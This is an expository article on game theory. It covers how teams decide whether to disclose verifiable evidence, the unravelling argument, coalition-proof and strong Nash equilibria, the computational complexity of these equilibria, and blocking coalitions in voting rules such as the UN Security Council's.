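# Coalition-proof equilibria in group decisions: how subgroups that can block an action limit what a team discloses

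## Background: equilibrium, joint decisions and evidence that can be withheld

In a team disclosure problem, several people share a piece of evidence and must decide together whether to show it to outsiders. Onuchic and Ramos (2023), in *Disclosure and Incentives in Teams*, describe a development team of engineers and marketers whose new product is technically impressive but badly packaged. If the team launches it, outsiders see good work by the engineers and poor work by the marketers. If the team delays, outsiders notice that there has been no launch, and how harshly they judge each group depends on which one they hold responsible for the delay.

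The engineers want to launch, the marketers may well prefer to wait, and the result depends on who can stop whom. Startup founders face the same kind of choice when they decide whether to pitch to investors, as do legislative committees when they decide whether to publish a report. Analysing such cases takes equilibrium theory, to work out which joint plans a group will stick to, and disclosure theory, to work out what outsiders infer when the group discloses nothing.

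### Players, payoffs and Nash equilibrium

A game consists of players, the strategies available to each of them, and a payoff to each player for every combination of strategies. A strategy is a plan for every situation the player might face. In a disclosure game, a member's strategy specifies whether the member recommends releasing or concealing each piece of evidence the team might hold. A payoff is a number representing how good the result is for that player, whatever the player cares about.

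We treat the engineers as one player and the marketers as another, and assume for now that the product would reflect fairly well on both. A launch is worth 2 to each group. Without a launch, outsiders think only moderately well of them, which is worth 1 to each. The product launches only if both groups recommend it. In the table, the engineers' payoff comes first.

| | Marketers recommend launch | Marketers recommend delay |
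|---|---|---|
| **Engineers recommend launch** | 2, 2 | 1, 1 |
| **Engineers recommend delay** | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no player gains by changing only their own. It is a Nash equilibrium for both the engineers and the marketers to recommend launch, because a group that switched to delay would lower its payoff from 2 to 1. It is also an equilibrium for both to recommend delay. If one group switched, the other would still block the launch, so the group that switched would still get 1. The other two cells are not equilibria, because the group recommending delay could switch and raise its payoff from 1 to 2.

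The delay equilibrium is an implausible prediction for colleagues who share an office, because both groups prefer the launch and a short conversation would settle the matter. Nash's test does not rule it out because the test changes one player's strategy at a time, and when both groups are refusing, neither can change the outcome alone. For this reason, Onuchic and Ramos require in the May 2023 draft of their paper that no joint change of votes be profitable. Otherwise their model would admit equilibria in which people vote as they do only because they believe their vote does not count.

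In this table, backing the launch never lowers a group's payoff, so a group that sees even a slight chance of the other's agreement should back it. This changes if backing the launch takes preparation that lowers a group's payoff by 0.5 whether or not the launch goes ahead. Two groups that back it then get 1.5 each, two that recommend delay still get 1 each, and a group that backs it alone gets 0.5. A group that switches from delay alone now loses 0.5, so it would need to put the chance of the other's agreement at one half or more before switching. Both groups would still gain if they switched together.

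When players can talk before they act, a sensible test has to consider coalitions, which are subgroups of any size, from a single player to the whole group. It should also consider whether a coalition's members would keep their agreement. Coalition-proofness therefore requires that no coalition can gain by a joint change of plan that its own members would keep to.

### Evidence that nobody can fake

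The table assumed that silence was worth 1. In a real disclosure problem, that value depends on what the observer thinks the team would have done with better or worse evidence. Economists first worked out the logic for a single sender with verifiable evidence, which the sender can withhold but cannot fake.

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, gives the example of a jeweller who states a diamond's weight and guarantees it in writing, so that the buyer can return the stone if an objective party finds it lighter. A doctor's claim to be the best ulcer specialist in the world can't be verified, because "best" has no meaning that anyone can check. Verifiable claims can still be vague. A jeweller with a one-ounce diamond may truthfully say that it weighs at least half an ounce, or say nothing, but may not say that it weighs two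 ounces. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, similarly assumes that a salesman can report or conceal each fact about a product but can't misreport it. A product demonstration or a truth-in-advertising law could prevent misreporting.

Grossman and Milgrom each showed that a seller with a poor product cannot pass for average by keeping quiet.

### Why one sender's silence unravels

An inventor working alone has a prototype whose value is 0, 1, 2 or 3, each equally likely. The inventor knows the value and can prove it at no cost. An observer knows the odds and knows that the inventor has the proof. The inventor's payoff is the actual value if the inventor shows the proof, or the observer's average estimate of the value if the inventor stays silent.

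Suppose the observer at first reads silence as no news at all. The average of the four values is 1.5, so silence is worth 1.5 to the inventor. An inventor with a 2 or a 3 does better by disclosing. But the observer can work this out too, and revises the estimate by Bayes' rule, which weights each value by its prior probability and by the chance that an inventor holding it would have stayed silent:

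$$\text{belief after silence}=\frac{\sum_v v\,P(v)\,s(v)}{\sum_v P(v)\,s(v)}$$

Here $P(v)$ is the prior probability of value $v$, and $s(v)$ is the probability that an inventor with that value says nothing. With 2 and 3 gone from the silent group, the belief is $(0\cdot\tfrac14+1\cdot\tfrac14)/\tfrac12=0.5$. Now an inventor with a 1 would rather disclose than be valued at 0.5. That leaves only 0, so the observer correctly infers from silence that the value is 0. An inventor with a 0 gets the same payoff either way, so they can stay silent.

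Economists call this chain of reasoning unravelling. The rounds are steps in an argument and don't have to take place. The same result also follows in a single step. If inventors with different values all stayed silent, the observer would credit each of them with the group's average, so whoever had the highest value would do better by disclosing it. Milgrom's proof reaches the same conclusion by comparing average payoffs with average values. Every inventor can secure their own value by disclosing it, so none ends up with less. But the observer's beliefs have to be right on average, so payoffs across all inventors must average 1.5, the same as the true values. One inventor could therefore get more than their own value only if another got less, so each gets exactly their own value.

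Grossman chose the setting least favourable to honesty, in which a monopolist sells a new product and has no hope of repeat custom. In his example, a closed box holds between 0 and 100 apples. If the seller says nothing, buyers assume the box is empty. If the seller promises "at least six", they assume it holds exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said seven. Where facts are easy to state and check, and lying is impossible or illegal, a law requiring sellers to disclose therefore adds nothing to what buyers learn.

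Nash equilibrium alone does not guarantee what Milgrom calls the buyer's "extreme skepticism". His sales game also has a Nash equilibrium in which the buyer has resolved to ignore every report and the salesman, knowing this, reports nothing useful. Neither gains by changing course alone. Milgrom sets this equilibrium aside as unnatural by requiring the buyer to form a reasonable conclusion from any report, expected or not, and act on it. Gieczewski and Titova (2026), in *Coalition-Proof Disclosure*, sum up the classic result as "skepticism toward silence forces full revelation". The coalitions in their title are groups of possible types of one sender, such as the inventor with a 2 and the inventor with a 3, not teams. Laboratory experiments can test whether real observers reason so far down the chain.

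### When the observer is unsure that there is any evidence

The argument depends heavily on the observer's certainty that the sender has something to show. In Milgrom's model, the buyer can in effect verify the statement "I have reported everything I know". He suggested, but did not pursue, a version in which the amount of data is random and nobody can check it.

In *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, Dye (1985) studies the problem in accounting. Managers often seem to withhold forecasts whose release would move the share price but not change the firm's future earnings, which is hard to reconcile with unravelling. One of his explanations is that investors cannot tell whether a silent manager is hiding a forecast or never had one. A manager with a good forecast can publish it, but a manager with no forecast cannot prove that there is none.

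The inventor's numbers show what changes. Suppose there is an even chance that the inventor has not tested the prototype and so has no evidence of its value. An untested prototype is worth 1.5 on average, and its inventor has to stay silent. The observer now faces a silent crowd made up of people with nothing to show and people with something to hide. What the observer should believe depends on which values an informed inventor withholds:

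| Values an informed inventor withholds | Belief after silence | Does the plan hold? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.20 | No: an inventor with a 1 would rather stay silent |
| 0 and 1 | 1.17 | Yes |
| 0, 1 and 2 | 1.29 | No: an inventor with a 2 would rather disclose |

Only the middle row is an equilibrium. Inventors with a 0 or a 1 stay silent and are valued at 1.17, so unravelling stops halfway. They gain at the expense of the untested inventors, who are worth 1.5 on average but are also valued at 1.17 because they can't be told apart from those hiding low results.

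The belief in the table falls and then rises as the inventor hides more values. A silent inventor becomes more likely to be hiding something, which lowers the belief, but the newly hidden values are better than those already hidden, which raises it. *Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs* (2026) explains that, for a sender who discloses everything above a cut-off, the second effect is larger only once the cut-off exceeds the belief. The equilibrium is at the turning point, where the observer's belief after silence is the lowest that any such cut-off could justify.

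Jung and Kwon (1988), in *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers*, developed the model further, and Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu (2026), in *Random Disclosure Costs*, restate the condition that fixes the cut-off. When disclosure is free it comes to

$$q\,(\mathbb{E}[x]-\tau)=(1-q)\int_{-\infty}^{\tau}F(x)\,dx$$

where $q$ is the probability that the sender has no evidence, $\mathbb{E}[x]$ the average value, $\tau$ the cut-off, which equals the belief after silence, and $F(x)$ the probability that the value is $x$ or less. On the left is the amount by which senders with nothing to show raise the average of the silent group above the cut-off. On the right is the amount by which senders in hiding drag it down. In the inventor's case $q$ is one half, $\tau$ is 7/6, and both sides come to 1/6.

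An informed sender can hide less when senders are more likely to have evidence. If the chance that the inventor has no evidence falls below one third, an inventor with a 1 discloses after all. At one tenth, the only informed inventors who stay silent are those with a 0, and the observer values silence at about 0.46. As the chance approaches zero, so does that value, and the original result returns. *Selective Disclosure in Overlapping Generations* (2026) describes the same pattern in Dye's model generally.

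Outside news can also prompt a sender to disclose evidence they had withheld. Suppose the observer learns from another source that the prototype is worth at most 1. If the inventor stays silent, the observer now values the prototype at only 0.5, so an inventor who had withheld evidence that it is worth 1 discloses it at once to raise that estimate. According to Kwon's abstract, a reassuring disclosure that follows bad news from another source is a sign that management had been withholding information.

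A sender can also disclose only part of the evidence. *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019) considers a hedge fund whose investors do not know how long it has been trading. The manager can present a short record of good returns and let investors assume there is no earlier record. Unravelling fails here too, because the manager cannot prove that nothing is missing.

So far, a single person has decided what to show. The observer may doubt that this person has any evidence, but knows they are free to release whatever they have. Onuchic and Ramos assume that a team, such as the engineers and marketers, always has evidence of its outcome, so the observer can't attribute silence to a lack of evidence, as in Dye's model. But the engineers may have had excellent work that they couldn't show because the marketers blocked the launch. An observer who sees no product cannot be sure which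 group had bad news, so it is less obvious that either deserves the worst interpretation. This raises the question of what happens to unravelling when no one person controls the disclosure.

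## Coalition-proofness: joint deviations that the deviators would keep to

To interpret a team's silence, an observer first has to predict which joint plans its members would settle on. Nash equilibrium allows too many, including the joint delay in the launch example. Testing plans against joint changes as well as individual ones requires deciding which joint changes should count.

### Strong Nash equilibrium

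In 1959 Robert Aumann proposed taking every joint deviation into account. In a strong Nash equilibrium, no coalition can change its strategies so that all its members gain while everyone else plays as before. Launching the product is a strong Nash equilibrium because neither group can get more than 2. Delaying it is not, because both groups would gain by switching together.

Aumann's condition is too demanding in other games, and the prisoner's dilemma is the standard example. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Moreno and Wooders (1996), in *Coalition-Proof Equilibrium*, use these payoffs:

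| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 cooperates** | 1, 1 | −1, 2 |
| **Player 1 defects** | 2, −1 | 0, 0 |

Defecting gives a player a higher payoff whatever the other player does, so mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium. But it is not a strong Nash equilibrium, because the players would each get 1 instead of 0 if they both switched to cooperation. The game therefore has no strong Nash equilibrium.

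Yet two players who agreed beforehand to cooperate would have no reason to trust the pact, because it isn't binding and each could raise their own payoff from 1 to 2 by breaking it. The possibility of such a pact is therefore a poor reason to reject mutual defection as a prediction.

### The 1987 definition

Bernheim, Peleg and Whinston (1987), in *Coalition-Proof Nash Equilibria I*, consider players who can discuss their strategies freely but cannot make binding commitments. Any meaningful agreement between such players has to be self-enforcing. It must therefore be a Nash equilibrium, but that is not sufficient, because a coalition may be able to arrange a joint deviation that is itself self-enforcing.

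This sounds circular, since the stability of an agreement now depends on the stability of the departures from it. Bernheim and his co-authors avoid the circle by starting with one-player games and working up. If everyone outside a coalition $S$ holds to their strategies, the members of $S$ are left with a smaller game among themselves. Let $G$ be the whole game, $s$ a set of strategies, $s_S$ the part that belongs to the coalition and $G/s_{-S}$ the smaller game. The definition then runs as follows:

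1. In a game with one player, a strategy is coalition-proof if no other strategy gives that player more.
2. In a game with $n$ players, assume that the definition already covers every game with fewer players. A set of strategies $s$ is self-enforcing if, for every coalition $S$ short of the whole group, $s_S$ is coalition-proof in $G/s_{-S}$.
3. A self-enforcing $s$ is coalition-proof if no other self-enforcing set of strategies gives every player more.

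In the prisoner's dilemma, the only coalitions smaller than the whole group are the two single players. By line 1, each player must defect when the other's choice is fixed, since defecting yields 2 rather than 1 if the other cooperates and 0 rather than −1 if the other defects. By line 2, mutual defection is therefore the only self-enforcing pair of strategies. Line 3 compares it only with other self-enforcing pairs, so it is coalition-proof even though mutual cooperation would give both players more.

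In a two-player game, line 2 is Nash's condition, and line 3 rules out a Nash equilibrium if another one is better for both players. In the launch table, this rules out the joint delay and keeps the launch.

### Three colleagues and a new firm

With three players, a pair can undo what the whole group has agreed. Suppose Anna, Ben and Clara each have a job worth 1. They could start a firm, but it works only if all three quit. Each privately decides whether to keep the job, quit and sign an equal contract, or quit and sign a two-person contract that excludes the third.

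| What they do | Payoffs |
|---|---|
| All three keep their jobs | 1 each |
| All three sign the equal contract | 2 each |
| Two sign the contract for two and the third signs the equal one | 3 each for the two, 0 for the third |
| Anything else | 1 for anyone who kept the job, 0 for anyone who quit |

The one-player test is easy to pass. If all three keep their jobs, someone who quits alone gets 0 instead of 1. If all three sign the equal contract, someone who switches alone gets 1 or 0 instead of 2. So both plans are Nash equilibria. The plan that cuts Clara out is not a Nash equilibrium, because she would rather keep her job.

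The coalition of Anna and Ben takes Clara's choice as given. If she keeps her job, the firm cannot work, and Anna and Ben do best to keep theirs. If she signs the equal contract, both signing the contract for two is a better equilibrium for them than joining her, since each gets 3 and neither would then back out alone. Signing the equal contract is therefore not coalition-proof in the game between Anna and Ben, so it is not self-enforcing in the game among all three.

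That leaves the plan in which everyone keeps their job. The whole group would gain by moving to the equal contract, but line 3 excludes that move because a pair would then desert it. Randomising does not help, since some pair would also desert any mixture that gave each of the three more than 1. Keeping the jobs is therefore coalition-proof, with a payoff of 1 each, even though the equal contract would give each of them 2.

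Moreno and Wooders prove that the definition has an equivalent form, which is often easier to use. A deviation by one player is always self-enforcing. A deviation by a larger coalition is self-enforcing if no smaller coalition within it has a further self-enforcing deviation that benefits all its own members. A set of strategies is coalition-proof if no coalition has a self-enforcing deviation that benefits all its members.

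The relation between the three concepts follows directly:

$$\text{strong Nash}\;\subseteq\;\text{coalition-proof}\;\subseteq\;\text{Nash}$$

A strong equilibrium withstands every joint deviation, including the self-enforcing ones, so it is coalition-proof. A coalition-proof equilibrium withstands every one-player deviation, so it is a Nash equilibrium. Neither converse holds in general. Mutual defection is coalition-proof but not strong, and the joint delay of the launch is Nash but not coalition-proof.

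The companion paper *Coalition-Proof Nash Equilibria II* (Bernheim and Whinston, 1987) applies the idea to competing firms choosing how much to produce, to firms trying to keep rivals out of a market, and to cooperation over a limited number of rounds.

### Agreements that rely on a shared coin

People who can talk can also agree to toss a coin and all act on the result. The 1987 definition leaves this out because players may only randomise independently. Moreno and Wooders use a three-player version of matching pennies to show why this matters. Each player chooses heads or tails. If all three choices match, players 1 and 2 win a penny each and player 3 loses two. Otherwise, player 3 wins two pennies and the others lose one each.

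This game has three Nash equilibria, and players 1 and 2 can improve on all of them. In the first, they both choose heads while player 3 chooses tails. They can switch together to tails and win, and neither will break the agreement because they then have the highest payoff in the game. The second equilibrium swaps heads and tails, and fails for the same reason. In the third, all three players randomise evenly, so their choices match only a quarter of the time and players 1 and 2 lose half a penny on average. If these two both choose heads instead, they match player 3 half the time and break even. The game therefore has no coalition-proof equilibrium in the 1987 sense.

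The game does have a sensible agreement. Players 1 and 2 toss a coin that player 3 cannot see and both follow it, while player 3 randomises evenly. Everyone breaks even on average. Players 1 and 2 can only lose by failing to match each other, and player 3 cannot predict which side they will choose. No coalition can include player 3, because player 3's interests are directly opposed to those of the other two.

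To cover such agreements, Moreno and Wooders replace separate strategies with a correlated strategy, a probability distribution $\mu$ over combinations of everyone's actions. They picture a mediator who draws a combination and mails each player a sealed envelope containing that player's own recommended action. A coalition deviates by sending its unopened envelopes to a new mediator, who reads them and gives the members new instructions. If $\eta_S(a_S\mid b_S)$ is the probability that the new mediator tells the members of $S$ to play $a_S$ when the envelopes said $b_S$, the deviation produces

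$$\tilde\mu(a_S,a_{-S})=\sum_{b_S}\mu(b_S,a_{-S})\,\eta_S(a_S\mid b_S)$$

Players outside the coalition still follow the instructions in their original envelopes. The rule for which deviations are self-enforcing is the same as before. A coalition-proof correlated equilibrium is a correlated strategy from which no coalition has a self-enforcing deviation that benefits all its members. In three-player matching pennies, the agreement with the hidden coin is the only coalition-proof correlated equilibrium.

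Correlation can also remove an equilibrium. In another of their examples, two firms decide whether to enter a market that has room for one. Each gets −2 if both enter and 0 if neither does. If only one enters, it gets 1 and the other gets −1. The game has a Nash equilibrium in which each firm enters with probability one half and expects −0.5. It is coalition-proof by the 1987 definition, because each of the other two Nash equilibria is worse for one of the firms. But firms that can talk could toss a coin to decide which of them enters. Each would then expect 0, and neither would gain by ignoring the result. So neither version's set of coalition-proof equilibria always contains the other's.

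Moreno and Wooders also give a condition that guarantees that a coalition-proof equilibrium exists. An action is strictly dominated if some other action or mixture of actions gives its player more whatever the others do. They first delete every strictly dominated action, then any action that has become strictly dominated in the smaller game, and continue until no strictly dominated actions remain. If some correlated strategy that uses only the surviving actions gives every player at least as much as any other such strategy, it is coalition-proof.

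A self-enforcing deviation by two or more players can only use surviving actions. If the deviators' plan required one of them to play a deleted action, that member could gain by switching to the better one, and a change by a single player always counts as self-enforcing. By assumption, the deviators can find nothing better among the surviving actions.

The same condition guarantees a coalition-proof equilibrium in the 1987 sense. It covers the prisoner's dilemma, where only defection survives, and the launch game, where launching gives both groups the most they can get. The condition isn't necessary, though. The example of the three colleagues doesn't meet it, because all their actions survive and no plan is best for everyone, but keeping the jobs is still coalition-proof.

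### An experiment with fifteen minutes of talk

Moreno and Wooders (1998), in *An Experimental Study of Communication and Coordination in Noncooperative Games*, had people play three-player matching pennies for money. The players, called Blue, Red and White, each chose a circle or a square, because "heads" and "tails" might have suggested tossing a coin. If all three figures matched, Blue and Red earned $7.50 each. Otherwise White earned $15.

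Before choosing, the three players exchanged messages by computer for 15 minutes, using a public window and a private one for each pair. Nobody knew who the others were, so nobody could credibly promise a later payment or punish a partner for breaking an agreement. The main experiment had 69 plays, and each participant played once.

| | How often Blue and Red win |
|---|---|
| Observed | 45% (31 of 69) |
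| Coalition-proof correlated equilibrium | 50% |
| Nash equilibrium in which all three randomise | 25% |
| Either of the other Nash equilibria | 0% |

Blue and Red chose the same figure in 59 of the 69 plays. Statistical tests firmly rejected the hypothesis that they chose independently and found no significant link between White's choice and either of theirs, which is the pattern the hidden coin would produce.

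In the other 10 plays Blue and Red failed to match, which should never happen if they follow the equilibrium exactly. The message logs explain most of these cases. In four, one player apparently proposed a change of figure at the last minute and left the other unsure what to do. In three, a player chose a different figure from the agreed one. In the log that Moreno and Wooders print, Red writes "let's pick the circle", Blue agrees, and Red then chooses the square.

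They therefore added slips to the model, so that with some probability a player picks a figure at random instead of the intended one. With an estimated slip rate of 16%, the coalition-proof correlated equilibrium fits the data well, but no mixture of the three Nash equilibria does, even with a slip rate of 54%. In further sessions, people played three times with new partners each time. The estimated slip rate was 15% for first plays, including those of the main experiment, and 3% for later ones. Blue and Red failed to match in only one of the 40 later plays.

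This is good evidence that two people with a shared interest and a private channel will act as a team, which Nash equilibrium does not take into account. It is much weaker evidence about self-enforcement. Blue and Red want exactly the same thing, so neither can gain by betraying the other. The agreement with the hidden coin also withstands every joint deviation, whether or not the deviators would keep to it, so a correlated version of Aumann's stricter test predicts the same behaviour. To separate the two ideas, an experiment would need a game like the three colleagues' one, in which the group can agree on something better but a pair would break the agreement.

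### When no plan is coalition-proof

Two-player games always have a coalition-proof equilibrium, but games with three or more players may have none, even if the players can base their choices on a shared coin flip. Moreno and Wooders take an example from Einy and Peleg that amounts to a game of choosing partners. Each of three players names one of the other two. If two players name each other, they share five units as in the table and the third gets nothing. If no two players name each other, everyone gets nothing.

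| Pair | Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 and 3 | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| 3 and 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 |

If players 1 and 2 pair up, player 2 gets a payoff of 2 and player 3 gets nothing. Players 2 and 3 would both gain by pairing up instead, since player 2 would get 3 and player 3 would get 2. Players 3 and 1 would then have the same motive to pair up and leave out player 2, which would in turn give players 1 and 2 a motive to pair up again.

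The proof covers every correlated equilibrium, including those that choose the pair by lot. The player with the lowest expected payoff gets at most 5/3, a third of the five units. Suppose this is player 1. Moreno and Wooders calculate that player 3 then expects at most 13/5. If these two name each other for certain, player 1 gets 2 and player 3 gets 3, so both gain. Player 3 has no reason to deviate further, as 3 is the highest payoff in the game. Player 1 has no reason to switch to naming player 2, who is still following the old plan and names player 1 too rarely for this to be worth more than 5/3. The deviation is therefore self-enforcing. The game is symmetric, so the same argument works whoever has the lowest payoff.

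A coalition-proof equilibrium can also fail to exist outside this kind of bargaining. Gieczewski and Titova, who study coalitions of possible types of a single sender, construct a game without one.

### Who can talk to whom, and when

The partner game also illustrates a restriction in the definition, which lets only members of a deviating coalition undo its plan. After players 1 and 3 have paired up, player 2 has nothing and could invite player 1 to switch. Both would gain, since player 1 would get 3 instead of 2 and player 2 would get 2 instead of nothing. This offer doesn't count under the definition because player 2 was not part of the coalition, so the pact between players 1 and 3 is classed as self-enforcing even though player 2 has the motive and the means to break it.

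The restriction does keep the definition workable, because each further deviation involves fewer players than the last and so the checking must end. Some later concepts of a credible deviation drop the restriction and let part of a breakaway coalition join players outside it. That is closer to how alliances break up, but offers can then cycle, as they do here, and the theory needs another rule for when to stop.

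Another objection is that the definition assumes any coalition can agree on a plan in private while everyone else carries on unaware. In many groups, some members cannot talk without the others present. Milgrom and Roberts answered this in 1996 with a version of the correlated concept in which only some coalitions can form.

The change can reverse a prediction. Suppose Anna, Ben and Clara can meet only as a group of three. No pair can now arrange the contract for two, so the equal contract is stable. Keeping their jobs is no longer an equilibrium, because the three can agree to leave together and will stick to that agreement. Each of them gets 2, which is 1 more than when pairs could talk privately.

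It also matters when the players talk. Moreno and Wooders assume that players plan deviations before opening their envelopes, while Einy and Peleg, who proposed a rival concept in 1995, assume they do so afterwards. The two versions give different results for the game of chicken, in which each player can yield or stand firm. If both yield, each gets 6. If only one yields, that player gets 2 and the other gets 7. If neither yields, both get 0.

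Suppose a mediator chooses with equal probability among the three combinations in which at least one player yields, and gives each player an instruction in a sealed envelope. Each player expects 5. If the mediator instead has both yield half the time and each player yield alone a quarter of the time, each expects 5.25 and still has no reason to disobey. Before opening their envelopes, both players prefer the second plan, so the first is not coalition-proof in the sense of Moreno and Wooders. After opening them, a player told to stand firm under the first plan is sure of 7 and will not renegotiate, so that plan passes Einy and Peleg's test.

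Einy and Peleg's version also assumes that players have already reported their private information truthfully. Moreno and Wooders let a coalition lie together. In one of their examples, player 1 in the matching pennies game makes no choice but privately sees whether a coin shows heads or tails. Players 1 and 2 win only if the coin and the other two players' choices all match. The mediator asks player 1 for the result, then tells player 2 to match the reported face and player 3 to choose the opposite. Players 1 and 2 always lose, and neither can change this alone. If player 1 lies, player 2 receives the wrong instruction, and if player 2 disobeys, player 3's choice still doesn't match the coin. But if player 1 lies and player 2 does the opposite of what the mediator says, all three faces match and the pair wins every time.

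### Computing equilibria when coalitions can deviate

A large game has too many coalitions and joint plans to check by hand, so computer scientists have studied how hard the search is. Gatti and Rocco (2013), in *On the complexity of strong Nash equilibrium*, start from the known result that finding a strong Nash equilibrium is NP-complete when the number of players is fixed, which means no fast method works for every such game unless P = NP. The difficulty comes entirely from equilibria in which players randomise, because a computer can quickly list and check the combinations of choices in which no one does.

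Gatti and Rocco prove that a strong equilibrium with randomisation can exist only if the payoffs line up exactly. With two players, the payoff pairs for all the combinations in use must lie on one straight line. Almost any small change to the payoffs breaks this alignment, so in nearly all games it is enough to check strategies without randomisation. *Strong Nash equilibria and mixed strategies* (2015) notes that an ordinary Nash equilibrium is easier to find than a strong one in the worst case, but harder once the payoffs have been slightly perturbed. A fast search for strong equilibria has limited value, though, because in many games it will find none.

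Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar (2026), in *Computing Equilibrium beyond Unilateral Deviation*, respond by looking for the plan that tempts coalitions least. For a correlated strategy $\pi$, they take each coalition $S$ and each joint action $\hat a_S$ to which it could switch, and average the members' gains. They then choose the $\pi$ that makes the largest of these averages as small as possible:

$$\min_{\pi}\;\max_{S,\,\hat a_S}\;\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{i\in S}\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\big[u_i(\hat a_S,a_{-S})-u_i(a)\big]$$

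Here $u_i$ is player $i$'s payoff. A solution always exists, because the formula asks only for the smallest possible temptation and not for none.

In their version of the prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation gives each player 0.6 and mutual defection gives each 0.2, while a lone defector gets 1 and the other player gets 0. In their solution, a fair coin picks one player to defect and the other cooperates. Each player's expected payoff is 0.5, and no coalition can raise its average payoff by more than 0.1. At mutual defection, the pair could gain 0.4 each by switching to cooperation.

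That comparison also shows how far they have moved from coalition-proofness, because the temptation that counts against mutual defection is the pact to cooperate, which neither player would keep. Averaging the gains assumes that members can compensate one another, so a coalition may count as tempted even if one of its members would lose. This assumption suits partners who can share their profits but is less suitable for colleagues who cannot pay each other.

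The search remains hard in general. Liu and colleagues prove that even an approximate solution is NP-hard to find when only single players can deviate. The difficulty depends on how the players' payoffs are linked. To measure this, they draw a network that connects two players whenever both affect the same person's payoff, and compute its treewidth, which is low for tree-like networks and high for densely connected ones. Their algorithm's running time grows exponentially with the treewidth but not with the number of players. Under a standard assumption in complexity theory, no algorithm can avoid this exponential growth.

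They also tested standard learning algorithms, in which each player adjusts to the others' past play. As randomly generated games grew larger, the plans these algorithms reached left more room for profitable deviations by one or two players. The stag hunt, like the launch game with preparation costs, has a good equilibrium and a bad one. The standard algorithms settled on the bad equilibrium, while the new method found the good one.

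Like Aumann, Liu and colleagues also consider a coalition that is tempted to deviate only if every member gains. Minimising that temptation is NP-hard, even approximately and even in games small enough to list every combination of actions. A team voting yes or no on a single action faces a much simpler problem, in which the strong and coalition-proof tests give the same result.

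## Blocking power: which subgroups can carry or stop a joint action

In a yes-or-no decision, a coalition's power depends on whether it can carry the action and whether it can stop it. Game theorists describe such a decision as a simple game, which consists of the members and a list of the coalitions that can carry the action. Freixas and Kurz (2017), in *Bounds for the Nakamura number*, set three conditions for this list. The whole group must be on it, the empty group must not, and any coalition that contains a listed one must be on it too.

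The coalitions on the list are the winning coalitions. Each can carry out the action if all its members agree, whatever the others say. A blocking coalition is a subgroup that can stop the action by jointly refusing, even if everyone else agrees.

Anyone who knows the winning coalitions can work out the blocking ones. Suppose the members of a coalition $B$ all refuse. At best, the action then has the support of everyone outside $B$. If those outsiders form a winning coalition, they can go ahead without $B$. If they don't, no smaller group of them does either, and the action fails. Writing $N$ for the whole group and $N\setminus B$ for the members outside $B$, this gives

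$$B \text{ is blocking}\iff N\setminus B \text{ is not winning}$$

The calculation also works in reverse, so a list of blocking coalitions completely describes a simple game, as *The Complexity of Testing Properties of Simple Games* (2008) points out.

Carrying and blocking are separate powers. Suppose a committee has two scientists and two lawyers, and needs the agreement of at least one of each to publish. The two scientists can block publication by both refusing, but they can't carry it without a lawyer. One scientist and one lawyer can carry it but can't block it, because the other two members can publish without them. *The topology of simple games* (2025), which gives this voting rule as an example, reserves the word "blocking" for coalitions that can stop an action but not carry it. Here, the word covers every coalition that can stop an action, including those that can also carry it.

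A veto player is a member who forms a blocking coalition alone, so every winning coalition includes that member.

### Votes needed to carry and votes needed to block

Under a $k$-of-$n$ rule, any $k$ of the $n$ members can carry the action. A coalition blocks if it leaves fewer than $k$ members outside, so blocking takes

$$n-k+1$$

members. If a committee of five needs four votes, any two members can block. If it needs three, blocking also takes three. Each extra vote needed for the action reduces by one the number of members needed to stop it.

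The UN Security Council combines a vote count with vetoes among its fifteen members, five of which are permanent: China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. Article 27 of the UN Charter, which appears in the United Nations' *Voting System*, requires nine votes in favour, "including the concurring votes of the permanent members", for any decision that is not procedural. Read literally, this means a winning coalition contains all five permanent members and at least four of the ten elected ones. Any permanent member can block such a decision alone, and any seven members can block it together because only eight remain to vote in favour.

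A single weighted vote gives the same result. Each permanent member has 7 votes, each elected member has 1, and an action needs 39 of the 45 votes to pass. All five permanent members and four elected ones together have 39, but without one permanent member, the other fourteen members together have only 38. A coalition can block an action if it has more than 6 votes, which is the total minus the quota. One permanent member has 7 votes, as do seven elected members together, so either can block.

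The members of a blocking coalition need not be allies or even vote the same way. On 30 December 2014, eight members of the UN Security Council voted for a draft resolution calling for an end to the Israeli occupation. The United States and Australia voted against it and five others abstained, so seven members withheld their support. Sievers and Daws (2015), in *Draft resolution on Palestine receives only eight affirmative votes*, explain that the American vote did not count as a veto because the draft lacked the nine votes it needed. Six members would not have been enough to block it, since a draft can pass with six members voting against it if nobody vetoes it, as Sievers and Daws note on The Procedure of the UN Security Council, the website that updates their book.

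In practice, a permanent member can also abstain, which denies the draft a vote but does not block it. According to The Procedure of the UN Security Council, the Council adopted resolution 2504 in 2020 although four permanent members abstained. The simple game therefore shows what a permanent member can stop, but a draft does not necessarily fail when a permanent member does not vote yes.

Blocking power also depends on how the Council classifies the question. On procedural matters, nine votes pass a decision even if a permanent member votes no, so only a group of seven or more members can block it. Security Council Report's *UN Security Council Working Methods* describes early disagreements over which matters were procedural. In 1949, the General Assembly recommended a list of issues that the Council should treat as procedural.

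### The disclosure rule

Onuchic and Ramos use a more general form of simple game in which chance can play a part. Their disclosure rule $D$ gives, for each set $X$ of members, the probability $D(X)$ that the team discloses its evidence when the members of $X$ recommend disclosure and the others recommend concealment. They make two assumptions:

1. The team follows a unanimous recommendation, so $D(N)=1$ and $D(\varnothing)=0$.
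2. More support never lowers the chance of disclosure. If $X$ is part of $X'$, then $D(X)\le D(X')$.

If every probability is 0 or 1, the rule is a simple game in which a coalition $X$ is winning when $D(X)=1$. A coalition $B$ is blocking when $D(N\setminus B)=0$.

| Disclosure rule | The team discloses when | Smallest blocking coalitions |
|---|---|---|
| Unilateral | At least one member recommends it | The whole team |
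| Leader | The leader recommends it | The leader alone |
| Consensus | Every member recommends it | Any one member |
| $k$-of-$n$ | At least $k$ members recommend it | Any $n-k+1$ members |

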